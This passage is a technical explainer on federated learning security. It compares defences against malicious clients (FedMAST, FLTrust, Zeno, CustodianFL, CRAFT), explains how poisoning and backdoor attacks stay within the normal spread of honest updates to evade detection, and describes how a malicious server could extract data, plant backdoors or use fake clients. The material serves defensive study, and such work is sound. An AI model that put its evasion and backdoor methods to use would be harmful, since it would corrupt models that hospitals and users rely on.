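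Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against a backdoor attack that aligns the changes in each layer with those of honest clients. Three of the ten clients in each round were malicious, and FedMAST flagged 99.7% of their updates. It flagged only 29.6% without the running average, and 34.6% when it used scores from single rounds that ignored the direction of the change.

The false positive rate in that test was 23%. The threshold makes some false alarms likely, because the server flags any client whose average is among the top 15% and above 0.5. The false alarms also fell repeatedly on the same clients. Over six attacks, FedMAST rejected updates from five honest clients 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In one experiment, Subramanian and colleagues found that such clients had labels much like everyone else's. A hospital in this position would lose most of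 its influence on the model without any obvious cause in its data.

FedMAST needs a stable identity for each client, though it can be a pseudonym. Subramanian and colleagues did not test attackers who return under new names. With 10 of 100 clients picked per round, a client takes about 50 rounds to appear the five times that the running average requires.

The main experiments also started with a record of 50 rounds without attacks. In one run without this record, the server accepted the malicious update in each of the first two rounds, and the backdoor worked about 20% of the time. FedMAST then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. The server tries to keep its record clean by adding nothing to it in rounds that look suspicious, but this works only if the server notices the attack.

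### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server that holds some clean data of its own can compute an update from it and use that as the standard. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, do this with a "root dataset" of only 100 examples. In each round the server trains the current global model on these examples, just as a client would, and gets its own update $\Delta_0$. Each client then receives a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

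$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (4, 3), which has length 5.

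| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (3, 4) |
| Honest, unusual data | (0, 2) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0, 5) |
| Malicious, reversed | (−8, −6) | −1.00 | 0 | – |
| Malicious, very large | (80, −60) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (4, −3) |

The plain average of the four updates is (18.75, −15), and the weighted average is about (2.2, 3.3). The fourth client still has some influence, but the size of its update no longer affects the result.

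FLTrust's standard for judging updates does not come from the clients, so it can work without an honest majority. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with non-IID digits, its accuracy under existing attacks stayed close to that of FedAvg without attacks, even when 90% of clients were malicious. Against attacks designed for FLTrust, the share of malicious clients it could withstand ranged from 40% to 60% or more, depending on the dataset. The model still learns mostly from the clients. Training on the server's 100 digits alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

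FLTrust needs no client record, so it can judge a phone the server has never seen. But it needs data that represent the whole federation. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. The table shows the error rate without an attack, then the highest rate under any of their attacks.

| Share of root data from one class | Digits | Colour photographs |
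|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5%, 6% | 18%, 20% |
| 40% | 6%, 8% | 18%, 27% |
| 60% | 8%, 13% | 21%, 68% |
| 80% | 11%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. At 60%, the photograph model seems almost normal until someone attacks it, so a server that monitors only the model's accuracy might not detect that its root data are inadequate. The same can happen if the clients' data drift and the server never refreshes the root dataset.

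Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data. They recommend that the operator collect the data itself, for instance by having employees label examples, instead of taking it from the internet.

Even good root data can lead the server to reject honest clients. In the three-client example, root data with the true average of 11 would give the server an update of +0.75. Client C's honest update is −3, so the server would give it a trust score of zero even though C holds half of all the data. Dou and colleagues report that FLTrust classified 75% to 89% of clients correctly when there was no attack, though the earlier doubt about their table applies here too.

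### Testing models on held-out data

The server can also use its trusted data as an exam, by measuring how well a client's model performs on examples that it did not train on. Zeno, which the survey *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes, gives each update a score with two parts. The first is the amount by which the update lowers the loss $L$ on the server's validation data, and the second is a penalty for large updates:

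$$\text{score}_i = L(w_t) - L(w_t + \Delta_i) - \rho\,\lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The server drops the updates with the lowest scores, so it has to know how many malicious clients to expect.

This can fail badly with non-IID data. In the three-client example, suppose the validation data have the true average of 11. The loss is 0.5 at the starting value of 10, and the honest local models of A, B and C have losses of 2, 12.5 and 8. Each client appears to have made the model much worse, although the weighted average of their updates reduces the loss to 0.03.

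*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by testing each client's effect on the combined model. The server aggregates the updates with and without that client and compares the two results on the validation data. In the example, the loss rises from 0.03 to 0.5 without A, to 2 without B, and to about 6.1 without C, so all three clients are useful.

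The server can compare either error rates or losses. Comparing losses worked as well or better, probably because a small change in a model can alter its loss but not its answers. But the method removes a fixed number of clients, so in the example it would still drop A if the server expected one attacker. It also failed against some attacks. One raised the error rate from 14% to 58% when the server compared losses and used Krum to aggregate the updates. A backdoored model can also pass any such test, because clean validation data do not contain the trigger.

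A server that has no trusted data can try to synthesize some. Dou and colleagues' method, SafeFL, makes 100 synthetic examples from the global models of the first 25 to 30 rounds. It adjusts the examples until training an early global model on them moves it towards a later one, and then compares the losses of the clients' models on them. To keep attackers out of those early global models, the server groups the clients' models in each round and averages only the largest group. The quality of the synthetic data therefore depends on most clients being honest in the early rounds.

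*FLShield* (2023) has randomly chosen clients test the models on their own data and report the results. Malicious testers can lie, so the server also filters out unusual reports, which again means comparing clients with each other.

### Using the past to trigger a second test

All these methods run in every round, so they can reject honest clients even when nobody is attacking. *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a quick test against past rounds that runs every round, and a stricter comparison of clients that runs only after an alarm. Han, Wu and colleagues published a later version, CustodianFL, in 2026, which also gives clients a cryptographic proof that the server ran the test correctly.

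1. In the cross-round check, the server computes the cosine similarity between each client's local model and two references, the last global model and the client's own last accepted model. If any similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, set at 0.5, it runs the second check. Otherwise it averages all the models as usual.
2. In the cross-client check, the server measures the distance between each local model and the last global model. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances and removes every model whose distance is greater than $\mu + \lambda\sigma$.
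3. It averages the remaining models and stores them as references for the next round.

To save computation, both checks use only the network's second-to-last layer. In one of the test models, this layer has 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters.

With a threshold of 0.5, the first check responds only to very large changes. A local model usually points in nearly the same direction as the global model it started from. If the update is at right angles to the global model and $r$ times as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. An update a tenth as long as the model gives a cosine of 0.995, and the cosine falls below 0.5 only when the update is more than 1.7 times as long as the model. In the 2026 tests, the check was right at least 93% of the time about whether there was an attack, but those attacks replaced a client's model with random values or greatly enlarged its update.

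The second check has the opposite problem. Han and colleagues describe it as the three-sigma rule, but they set $\lambda$ to 0.5 because that worked best when four of ten clients were malicious. Setting $\lambda$ to 3 could not have worked, because masking limits the scores of four equally distant malicious models among ten to about 1.16.

The lower threshold also excludes honest clients. If distances follow a normal distribution, as Han and colleagues assume, about 31% of honest models exceed $\mu + 0.5\sigma$. A false alarm in the first check would therefore exclude nearly a third of the honest clients from that round. Drift or non-IID data can cause such an alarm by making an honest model differ sharply from a reference.

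CustodianFL needs a stable identity for each client and earlier models that the server can trust. In the first round there are no earlier models, so the server uses m-Krum to choose half of the clients' models and takes their average as the reference. This requires at least half of the clients to be honest. If a malicious model is accepted, it becomes that client's reference for the next round and affects the global model, so the same tampering is then less likely to be detected. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a client's model with only the last global model when the client has been away for a long time.

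Attackers also receive the global model and can deliberately stay close to it. For this case, Han and colleagues offer a version that stores no past models and builds a new reference each round by applying m-Krum to the current client models. The first check then no longer depends on past models being clean, but it becomes another comparison between clients and fails if most of them are malicious.

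## How much harm can stay within the normal spread?

The tests described so far check whether an update lies unusually far from a reference, such as the other updates, the client's own past updates or the server's trusted update. An attacker who knows roughly how far honest updates stray can stay within that distance and still do a lot of damage in a model with many parameters.

### The room among honest updates

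Suppose the clients' data are IID, so that every honest update is the same true update $\mu$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. The difference between two honest updates then has variance $2\sigma^2$ in each parameter, so the squared distance between them is $2d\sigma^2$ on average.

Now suppose a malicious client sends $\mu$ shifted by $z\sigma$ in every parameter. Its distance from an honest update comes from the shift and from the honest client's noise, so the average squared distance is

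$$d\,(z^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^2) = d\sigma^2(1+z^2)$$

When $z$ is 1, the malicious update is as far from an honest update as two honest updates are from each other, and when $z$ is smaller, it is closer. Checking parameters one at a time doesn't expose it either, because at $z = 1$ about 16% of honest clients send a higher value for any given parameter.

The shift is still large compared with the error in the server's average. Its length is $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while the average of $n$ honest updates has an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 honest clients and $z = 1$, the shift is ten times the error. Averaging dilutes the shift, but the shift points the same way in every round, while the noise changes direction. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, one round moves the average by $0.2\sigma\sqrt{d}$ and adds noise of about $0.09\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to $20\sigma\sqrt{d}$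 and the noise to only about $0.9\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In practice, the honest clients pull the model back as it drifts, which limits the damage.

Robust aggregation can increase the harm. Suppose 24% of clients shift every parameter by $\sigma$. The average moves by $0.24\sigma$, but the median moves further. Half of all clients lie below the median, and since those are all honest, they make up 0.5/0.76, or 66%, of the honest clients. If honest values are normally distributed, the median is therefore $0.41\sigma$ above the true value.

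Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, does worse still. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its 37 nearest neighbours. At $z = 1$, an honest update scores $37 \times 2 = 74$ in units of $d\sigma^2$. A malicious update has 11 identical copies at distance zero and 26 honest neighbours, so it scores $26 \times 2 = 52$ and Krum selects it.

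These calculations cover tests that measure overall distance or check one parameter at a time. A server that knew the direction of the shift could measure the updates along that direction alone. Honest updates would have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along it, and the malicious one would be $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their mean, or 1,000 standard deviations for a million parameters and $z = 1$. MANDERA's rank test also detected small uniform shifts.

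However, the server doesn't know the direction in advance, and real honest updates are not independent noise. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani point out in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) that honest updates vary much more in some directions than in others, and that common robust rules tolerate larger deviations in those directions. An attacker who shifts the model in those directions is harder to detect.

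### Measured damage

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, tested such shifts on 51 clients with IID data. The malicious clients estimated the honest average and spread from their own data alone. One test used a classifier for colour photographs that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell relative to that baseline by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. With Krum, 5% of clients were enough to reduce accuracy by a third.

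Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift among all the clients. Bulyan discards many updates before it averages, so any malicious updates that survive can make up nearly half of those left. But a server can't safely use plain averaging, because a single client could then distort the result with an enormous update.

A backdoor can work with even smaller deviations. In another test by Baruch and colleagues, 24% of clients sent updates within a fifth of a standard deviation of the honest average in every parameter, yet taught the model to respond to a bright square in the corner of an image. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time with the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the photographs, it worked 81% to 95% of the time with those three rules but only 7% with plain averaging. Ordinary accuracy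 on the photographs fell by 4 to 8 points, which a server might not notice if it didn't know what accuracy to expect.

Later attacks were designed to cause the largest shift that a defence would accept. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* presented an attack for each aggregation rule. This approach is now usually called the Fang attack, after the paper's first author. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced Min-Max, which works without knowledge of the rule. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Min-Max keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update below the greatest distance between any two honest updates, which is close to the condition calculated above.

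These attacks assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests whether they need to. In its attack, each malicious client acts alone and knows only its own data and the global models it has received. The client uses the typical change between successive global models to estimate how much deviation the server will tolerate.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed in their test on colour photographs, with 50 clients, IID data and 20% of the clients malicious. LIE is the attack by Baruch and colleagues.

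| Rule | Accuracy without attack | LIE | Fang | Min-Max | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 51.2 |
| m-Krum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | not tested | 7.7 | 8.8 |

A loss of 76.5 points leaves a model no better than chance. The median, trimmed mean and m-Krum usually reduced the damage but still lost between 13 and 52 points. Unlike in 2019, plain averaging did not do best against LIE here, so the earlier result seems to depend on the model and the number of clients. FLTrust did much better than the rest because it judges updates against trusted data instead of other clients' updates, which makes it harder to hide an attack within their normal spread. Unbalanced trusted data weakened it here too, and accuracy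 on shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as Mouri and colleagues increased the imbalance.

An attacker can also learn from the server's responses. In McGaughey and colleagues' attack, a malicious client checks whether the latest global model shows signs of its backdoor. If not, the client makes its next update more like an ordinary one. The experiments had ten clients with IID data, one of them malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor worked with and without this adjustment.

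| Rule | Clothing images | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 3.1%, 100% |
| m-Krum | 0.4%, 99.2% | 1.4%, 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0.0%, 96.1% | 0.8%, 82.1% |
| Median | 24.3%, 20.4% | 18.4%, 29.4% |

The rules that select whole updates almost completely stopped the simple backdoor but failed once the malicious client adapted. The median let some of the simple backdoor through, but its results changed much less when the client adapted. McGaughey and colleagues suggest that an attacker finds it harder to tell how much a parameter-by-parameter rule like the median has taken from its update.

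These results probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. For each rule, McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring similarity to ordinary updates and reported the one that worked best. One of them, cosine similarity, gave no improvement against Krum. The attack was also sometimes noticeable, since ordinary accuracy on the clothing images fell from 88.2% to 81.7% with Krum.

A defender can respond by measuring something the attacker has not tried to match. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) have the server compress each update and record five quantities, including the compression error, the change in the number of near-zero values and the compressed size. Their method, CRAFT, gives less weight to clients whose results differ from the majority's. With 9 of 25 clients malicious and IID data,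 CRAFT was the most accurate of seven methods in 7 of 18 tests and within 1.7 points of the best in the others. The gain is modest, and the attackers in these tests had not adapted to CRAFT.

Shome and Eiers also argue that hidden updates should not be too worrying, because a change too small to affect the compression results is also less likely to affect the model much. This is plausible for attacks on overall accuracy, which CRAFT is designed to stop, but less reassuring for backdoors, which CRAFT does not address. In Baruch and colleagues' tests, backdoors worked with shifts of a fifth of a standard deviation.

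### When honest clients really differ

With non-IID data, honest updates differ even without noise. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the average of all honest clients' gradients. The squared distance between two honest updates then averages $2(d\sigma^2 + \zeta^2)$. A malicious update at distance $s$ from the honest average is no farther from honest updates than they are from each other as long as

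$$s^2 \leq d\sigma^2 + \zeta^2$$

Clients can reduce $\sigma$ by using more examples in each step, but $\zeta$ stays the same however many examples they use.

If half of the clients are malicious, the server can't tell which half is honest. When honest clients really differ from each other, a malicious minority is enough to cause the same problem. In the earlier example, five hospitals sent updates near 1 and two children's hospitals sent −2. If those two are malicious, the right answer is the average of the other five, 1.02. If they are honest, it is the average of all seven, 0.16. Whatever answer the server gives will be off by at least 0.43 in one of the two cases.

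The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose a share $\delta$ of clients send an update $a$ and the rest send 0. The right answer is 0 if the first group is malicious and $\delta a$ if it is honest, so the server must be off by at least $\delta a/2$ in one case. When everyone is honest, the variance of the updates is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)a^2$. The squared error in the worse case is therefore at least

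$$\left(\frac{\delta a}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} \;\geq\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}$$

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove that no training algorithm, however many rounds it runs, can guarantee that the squared length of the gradient at its final model falls below the order of $\delta\zeta^2$. At the best model, this length would be zero. The bound is proportional to $\delta$, the share of malicious clients, so a federation with very different clients can still do well if very few of them are malicious.

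Karimireddy and colleagues also found that robust rules can do badly on non-IID data even when every client is honest. They sorted images of handwritten digits by class, made some digits much rarer than others and divided the images among 20 clients. Accuracy was 98.8% with plain averaging but 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with the geometric median and 80.4% with the ordinary median. The models trained with the robust rules had learned the most common digits but largely failed to learn the rest.

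An attacker can produce a similar effect without sending an abnormal update. Karimireddy and colleagues had 5 of 25 clients copy one honest client's updates in every round, which gave that client's data too much influence. This did little harm with IID data, but with non-IID data accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 78.9% with the geometric median, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. The server could check for exact duplicates, but each copy is otherwise as normal as the honest update it came from.

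The proposed remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying the robust rule. The group averages are more alike than the individual updates, but one malicious client can corrupt its group's average. With groups of two, accuracy under the copying attack rose to 91.2% with the geometric median, 78.6% with the median and 53.2% with Krum.

The limit may also not apply to a large enough model. If the model can fit every honest client's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero as it approaches the best solution. The honest updates then become more alike, so a malicious update can deviate less without standing out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best solution if this condition holds and the share of malicious clients is small enough. They consider the condition realistic for modern networks. It would fail if two hospitals routinely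 gave different diagnoses for the same kind of scan, because no model could match both.

On shopping records, Mouri and colleagues' attack removed fewer points of accuracy as the clients' data became less alike. But accuracy without an attack fell too, so there was less to lose. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that the server had become better at recognising malicious updates, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that non-IID data help the attacker.

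### How many clients could an attacker control?

Most of these experiments assume that between 10% and 36% of clients are malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unrealistic for phones. An app such as Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy the devices or break into them, avoid security software and keep up with changes in the app. Someone able to do that could make money more directly, for instance by stealing bank logins.

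Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control the updates of at most 0.01% of clients, or falsify the data of at most 0.1%. At these levels, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point when the server used m-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. Even when 0.1% of clients sent malicious updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy did not fall with m-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm-bounding. They conclude that a simple limit on length is enough to protect a large federation from attacks on its accuracy.

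Their case for plain averaging is weaker. With 0.01% of clients malicious, they report that accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on colour photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwritten characters, the introduction gives a loss of ten points, but the results section gives about two.

The number of clients per round also matters, because one enormous update can ruin a plain average. In these experiments the server picked 25 to 50 clients per round. With 50 clients and 0.01% of the population malicious, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200. At the same malicious fraction, a server that picks 5,000 phones, the top of the range for real systems, would include at least one malicious client in about 39% of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that larger rounds make this attack stronger.

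Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is safe. They argue that malware could infect many phones and make each one tamper on its own, without coordination. This removes one of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, but the attacker would still have to infect the phones and avoid detection. Most of Mouri and colleagues' experiments had 20% malicious clients, and the lowest share they report is 1%, which is 100 times the estimate they dispute. Their results show that an attacker with enough clients doesn't need to coordinate them, but not that an attacker could get that many.

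Chen and colleagues tested more modest attackers in their 2026 study of federated learning in practice. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, unequal computing power and unreliable connections, and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each round and used plain averaging. They reported results only for backdoors, so their study doesn't directly test Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusions about accuracy.

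Several backdoors that had worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions became unreliable. On shopping records, one worked well at a particular share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which would have alerted the operator. On hospital discharge records, three of the four attacks worked poorly at every share, while the fourth, which targets rare kinds of input, worked consistently. Several attacks remained effective on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research exaggerated the threat from backdoors, but that the threat is real.

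The study partly supports the argument that researchers have overstated client attacks, because random selection and varied clients make attacks less dependable. But even the smallest share of malicious clients tested was ten to a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimates for phones, and the server had no defence. The study therefore provides little evidence about a backdoor attempted by one phone in 10,000 against a server that limits the length of updates.

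In a federation of institutions, one compromised member can be a large share of the clients. It would be 25% of the four-centre Cancer AI Alliance, and Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate even one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, because the attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, or a member would have to break its contract. For this kind of federation, they tested only falsified data and found it completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. Safety from malicious updates in a small consortium therefore depends more on the members' security and honesty than on the aggregation rule.

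Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider who could plausibly control more than 10% of an app's clients. Their example is an insider at the company that makes the app, who they note could probably control the server as well.

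## Which assumptions of these tests fail when the server is the suspect?

An insider who controls the server can change the global model directly and doesn't need malicious clients. The tests described so far can't expose this because the server runs them. Research on robust aggregation assumes a reliable server, as Liao, Li and Wang (2026) note in *EIFL*.

When a client uses these tests to check the server, five of their assumptions fail and two hold only in a weaker form.

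| What the test relies on | Server tests a client | Client tests the server |
|---|---|---|
| Several values to compare | Tens to thousands of updates per round | One global model per round |
| An honest majority | Most senders are honest | There is only one sender |
| A threshold out of the suspect's reach | The server sets and applies it | The suspect may have written the software that applies it |
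| A cheap response | Drop the update and carry on | Skip the round or leave the training |
| Dilution | Averaging shrinks a bad update | The server can replace the whole model |
| A record of past behaviour (survives) | Good for hospitals, thin for phones | The same, but the server chooses which rounds the client sees |
| Trusted data (survives) | A small set that the server collects | The client's own data, which may be unusual |

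### The assumptions that fail

Cross-client tests cannot flag an outlier when there is only one value. The highest possible z-score among $n$ values is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is zero when $n$ is 1, and the median of one value is the value itself. Other clients' copies of the global model don't enlarge the sample, because an honest server sends everyone the same one. Comparing copies could reveal that the server had sent different models to different clients, but not that a model they all received was wrong. A client can look for odd patterns among the millions of parameters in its model, but it has no known honest model from the same round to compare it with.

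The assumption of an honest majority also fails, because a client receives models from only one sender, so the malicious share is either zero or 100%. Collecting models over more rounds doesn't help much, since the same server produces all of them.

Researchers who study malicious clients often assume that the attacker knows a great deal. In *PerDoor* (2022), for example, the attacker knows the server's defence and all its settings but can't tamper with them. A malicious server may be able to tamper as well. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues observe that phone owners mostly can't inspect the client software, and that whoever runs the server usually also writes the software for verifying it. A company that runs the server could therefore ship an app with a weak test or none. A hospital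 can write its own test, but a server operator who knows how it works could try it out on similar public data before sending an altered model, lacking only the hospital's own records.

A client also has fewer ways to respond to an alarm than a server does. It can't ignore the suspicious model and continue from its own last one, because averaging works well only when all clients start from the same parameters. If one of four hospitals leaves, it gives up a model trained on the other three hospitals' patients, and the other three are no safer. Boenisch and colleagues add that users don't always control whether they take part.

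A single malicious client is conspicuous because averaging dilutes its update. In the three-client example, client A has a quarter of the weight and the other two updates cancel, so to move the global model from 10 to 20 it has to send +40 instead of its honest +3. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) showed that one participant can replace the joint model in this way with a version that is just as accurate on the main task but contains a backdoor. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that without such a replacement, the other participants' updates dilute the backdoor and the global model soon forgets it. A malicious server avoids this dilution because it can send out 20 directly.

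### What a malicious server might want

The first possible aim is to extract a client's data. The model's parameters determine how much an update reveals about each training example, so a server can choose parameters that make it reveal more. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulated clients that computed gradients on batches of 128 small colour photographs. After one round, the server could recover a good copy of one photograph from 94% of the batches. When secure aggregation combined the updates of four clients with 128 photographs between them, the figure was 44%.

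Some extraction methods need updates from the same client over several rounds, but many need only one. Boenisch and colleagues describe an "occasionally malicious" server, which cheats in a few rounds and trains a useful model in the others. The altered model never has to become part of the final product, so the client that received it may be the only party able to notice, and only during that round. The harm occurs when the client sends its update, so a test that runs before then can prevent it.

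The second aim is to degrade the model, the kind of tampering Liao and colleagues mainly consider. One bad round in the middle of training may do little lasting damage. In the three-client example, an honest round moves the model three quarters of the way to the true average of 11. If the server sends out 24.25 once and is honest afterwards, the next two models are 14.31 and 11.83. To spoil the finished model, the server has to tamper near the end or keep tampering.

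Any client with labelled test data, such as a centre in the Cancer AI Alliance, could notice a badly degraded model. A loss of a few points of accuracy is harder to notice, because no client knows how accurate the model would have been without tampering. The operator usually wants the model to work, so sabotage seems more likely to come from an intruder.

The third aim is a backdoor. The server needs only one round if it inserts the backdoor after the final honest average, because no client will train the model again. Honest training may gradually remove a backdoor inserted earlier, as it does with one from a client.

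Planting a backdoor is the hardest of the three aims to notice. A model with a backdoor can perform well on ordinary inputs, as *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) explains, so the hospitals' test records wouldn't reveal it. The first person able to notice it might be a patient or user who never took part in the training.

### Powers beyond the model

The server also decides who takes part in each round. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) considers a server that follows the training protocol exactly but manipulates this choice and colludes with some dishonest clients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients collude with the server and each round has ten participants. If the selection is random, the chance that a given client's nine companions are all dishonest is less than one in $10^{16}$. A server that makes the selection itself can arrange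 this in any round. It can then subtract the nine updates it knows from the total to recover the remaining client's update, despite secure aggregation. No test of the global model could detect the manipulation, because the server still computes the model correctly.

The server can invent clients for this instead of recruiting real ones. In the three-client example, the clients' weighted contributions were 300, 600 and −600, and secure aggregation showed the server only their sum, 300. If B and C are fakes that send zero, the sum is still 300, but now it is A's contribution alone. A can't tell the difference, and the server can still send out the same 10.75.

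Boenisch and colleagues measured how much real clients in a round protect a targeted client from a malicious server. Each round had 50 participants with 20 images each and used secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a small share of the total noise. The server also altered the model to make extraction easier. When every participant except the target was fake, the server could isolate about 87% of the target's images, according to their table (the text gives 95%). The share fell to 40% with ten real clients in the round, 13% with 30, and zero with 40.

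The isolated images were noisy, but less so than the protocol intends. If 100 clients take part, each adds noise with about a tenth of the standard deviation of the intended total. Fake clients add none, so the target's update carries only the target's own noise. Boenisch and colleagues reduced this noise further by averaging several copies of the same image.

A server operator can add fake clients to a real system. For a research project, Google researchers added 189 fake devices to Gboard's training, where they took part alongside real phones. Clients can't check who else is in a round because they have no direct channel to each other. A proof that every participant calculated its update correctly wouldn't help, because a fake client can do its calculations correctly and still reveal the result to the server. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes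 scalable defences against fake clients as an open problem.

Finally, the server chooses the initial model. If that model is supposed to be random, a client can check that its parameters look like draws from the agreed distribution. But if training starts from an existing model, the client gets whatever that model contains, and a backdoor already in it never shows up as a change. The four cancer centres that are fine-tuning MedGemma train only small add-on modules, so the rest of the model stays as they received it.

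### What a client can still use

A client can save the global models it receives and check whether the latest one follows plausibly from the earlier ones. Hospitals that take part in every round can have a complete record, but phones can't. Daly and colleagues give figures for the Gboard system that Google has now replaced. While it trained one English model, a phone could take part in at most eight of the first 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. Training a Japanese model took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, and 8.5 million phones took part, about 2.3 times each on average. Many of them would have had at most one earlier model to compare with.

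The server's control over client selection weakens this record further. A malicious server can leave a client out for a long time before sending it an altered model, and the client will then expect a large change. The record also can't expose a server that has tampered consistently since the first round, just as FLDetector struggles to detect a client that has sent tampered updates from the start.

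The client's own data are more dependable in that the server didn't collect them and so couldn't poison them, but they represent only one client. Client C in the example has an average of 6. When an honest server moves the global model from 10 to 10.75, the loss measured against C's average rises from 8 to about 11.3, even though the loss against the true average falls from 0.5 to 0.03. A test that flagged any model that did worse on local data would therefore wrongly flag an honest server.

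### Is a malicious server a realistic threat?

Researchers disagree about whether to design for a malicious server or only for an honest-but-curious one. Making a server malicious requires changing the code it runs, and Daly and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that the honest-but-curious model represents an attacker who can't do that.

The sceptics' best evidence suggests that an honest-but-curious server may not learn much. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct training images from clients' updates without altering the model. They made the task easy by giving the attacker each image's label and an update from a single training step on one image. Of the five modern image classifiers they tested in standard form, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable reconstruction, which became noise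 once the client trained on two images together. The attack also failed on three object detectors when clients trained them in the normal way.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about honest-but-curious servers and add that FedAvg's multiple local steps give some protection. They find that attacks that alter the model work much better, but consider them impractical because clients can easily detect them. Valadi and colleagues likewise treat malicious servers as a separate threat that clients can detect and deal with.

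These results are less reassuring for hospitals. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. They also tested only image models, used one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data.

Garov and colleagues argue that the honest-but-curious threat model underestimates the risk, because real servers can be malicious or compromised. The weakness of passive attacks supports their concern as much as the sceptics' view, since an attacker who learns little by following the protocol has a reason to break it. A server can also alter the model without much outside knowledge. The server in *No More Guessing* (2026) knows only the range of the input values and can't change the model's architecture.

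The server could be malicious without the whole company being dishonest. Boenisch and colleagues cite research showing that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change to a company's code. If they colluded, they could cheat in a few rounds while the model continued to improve.

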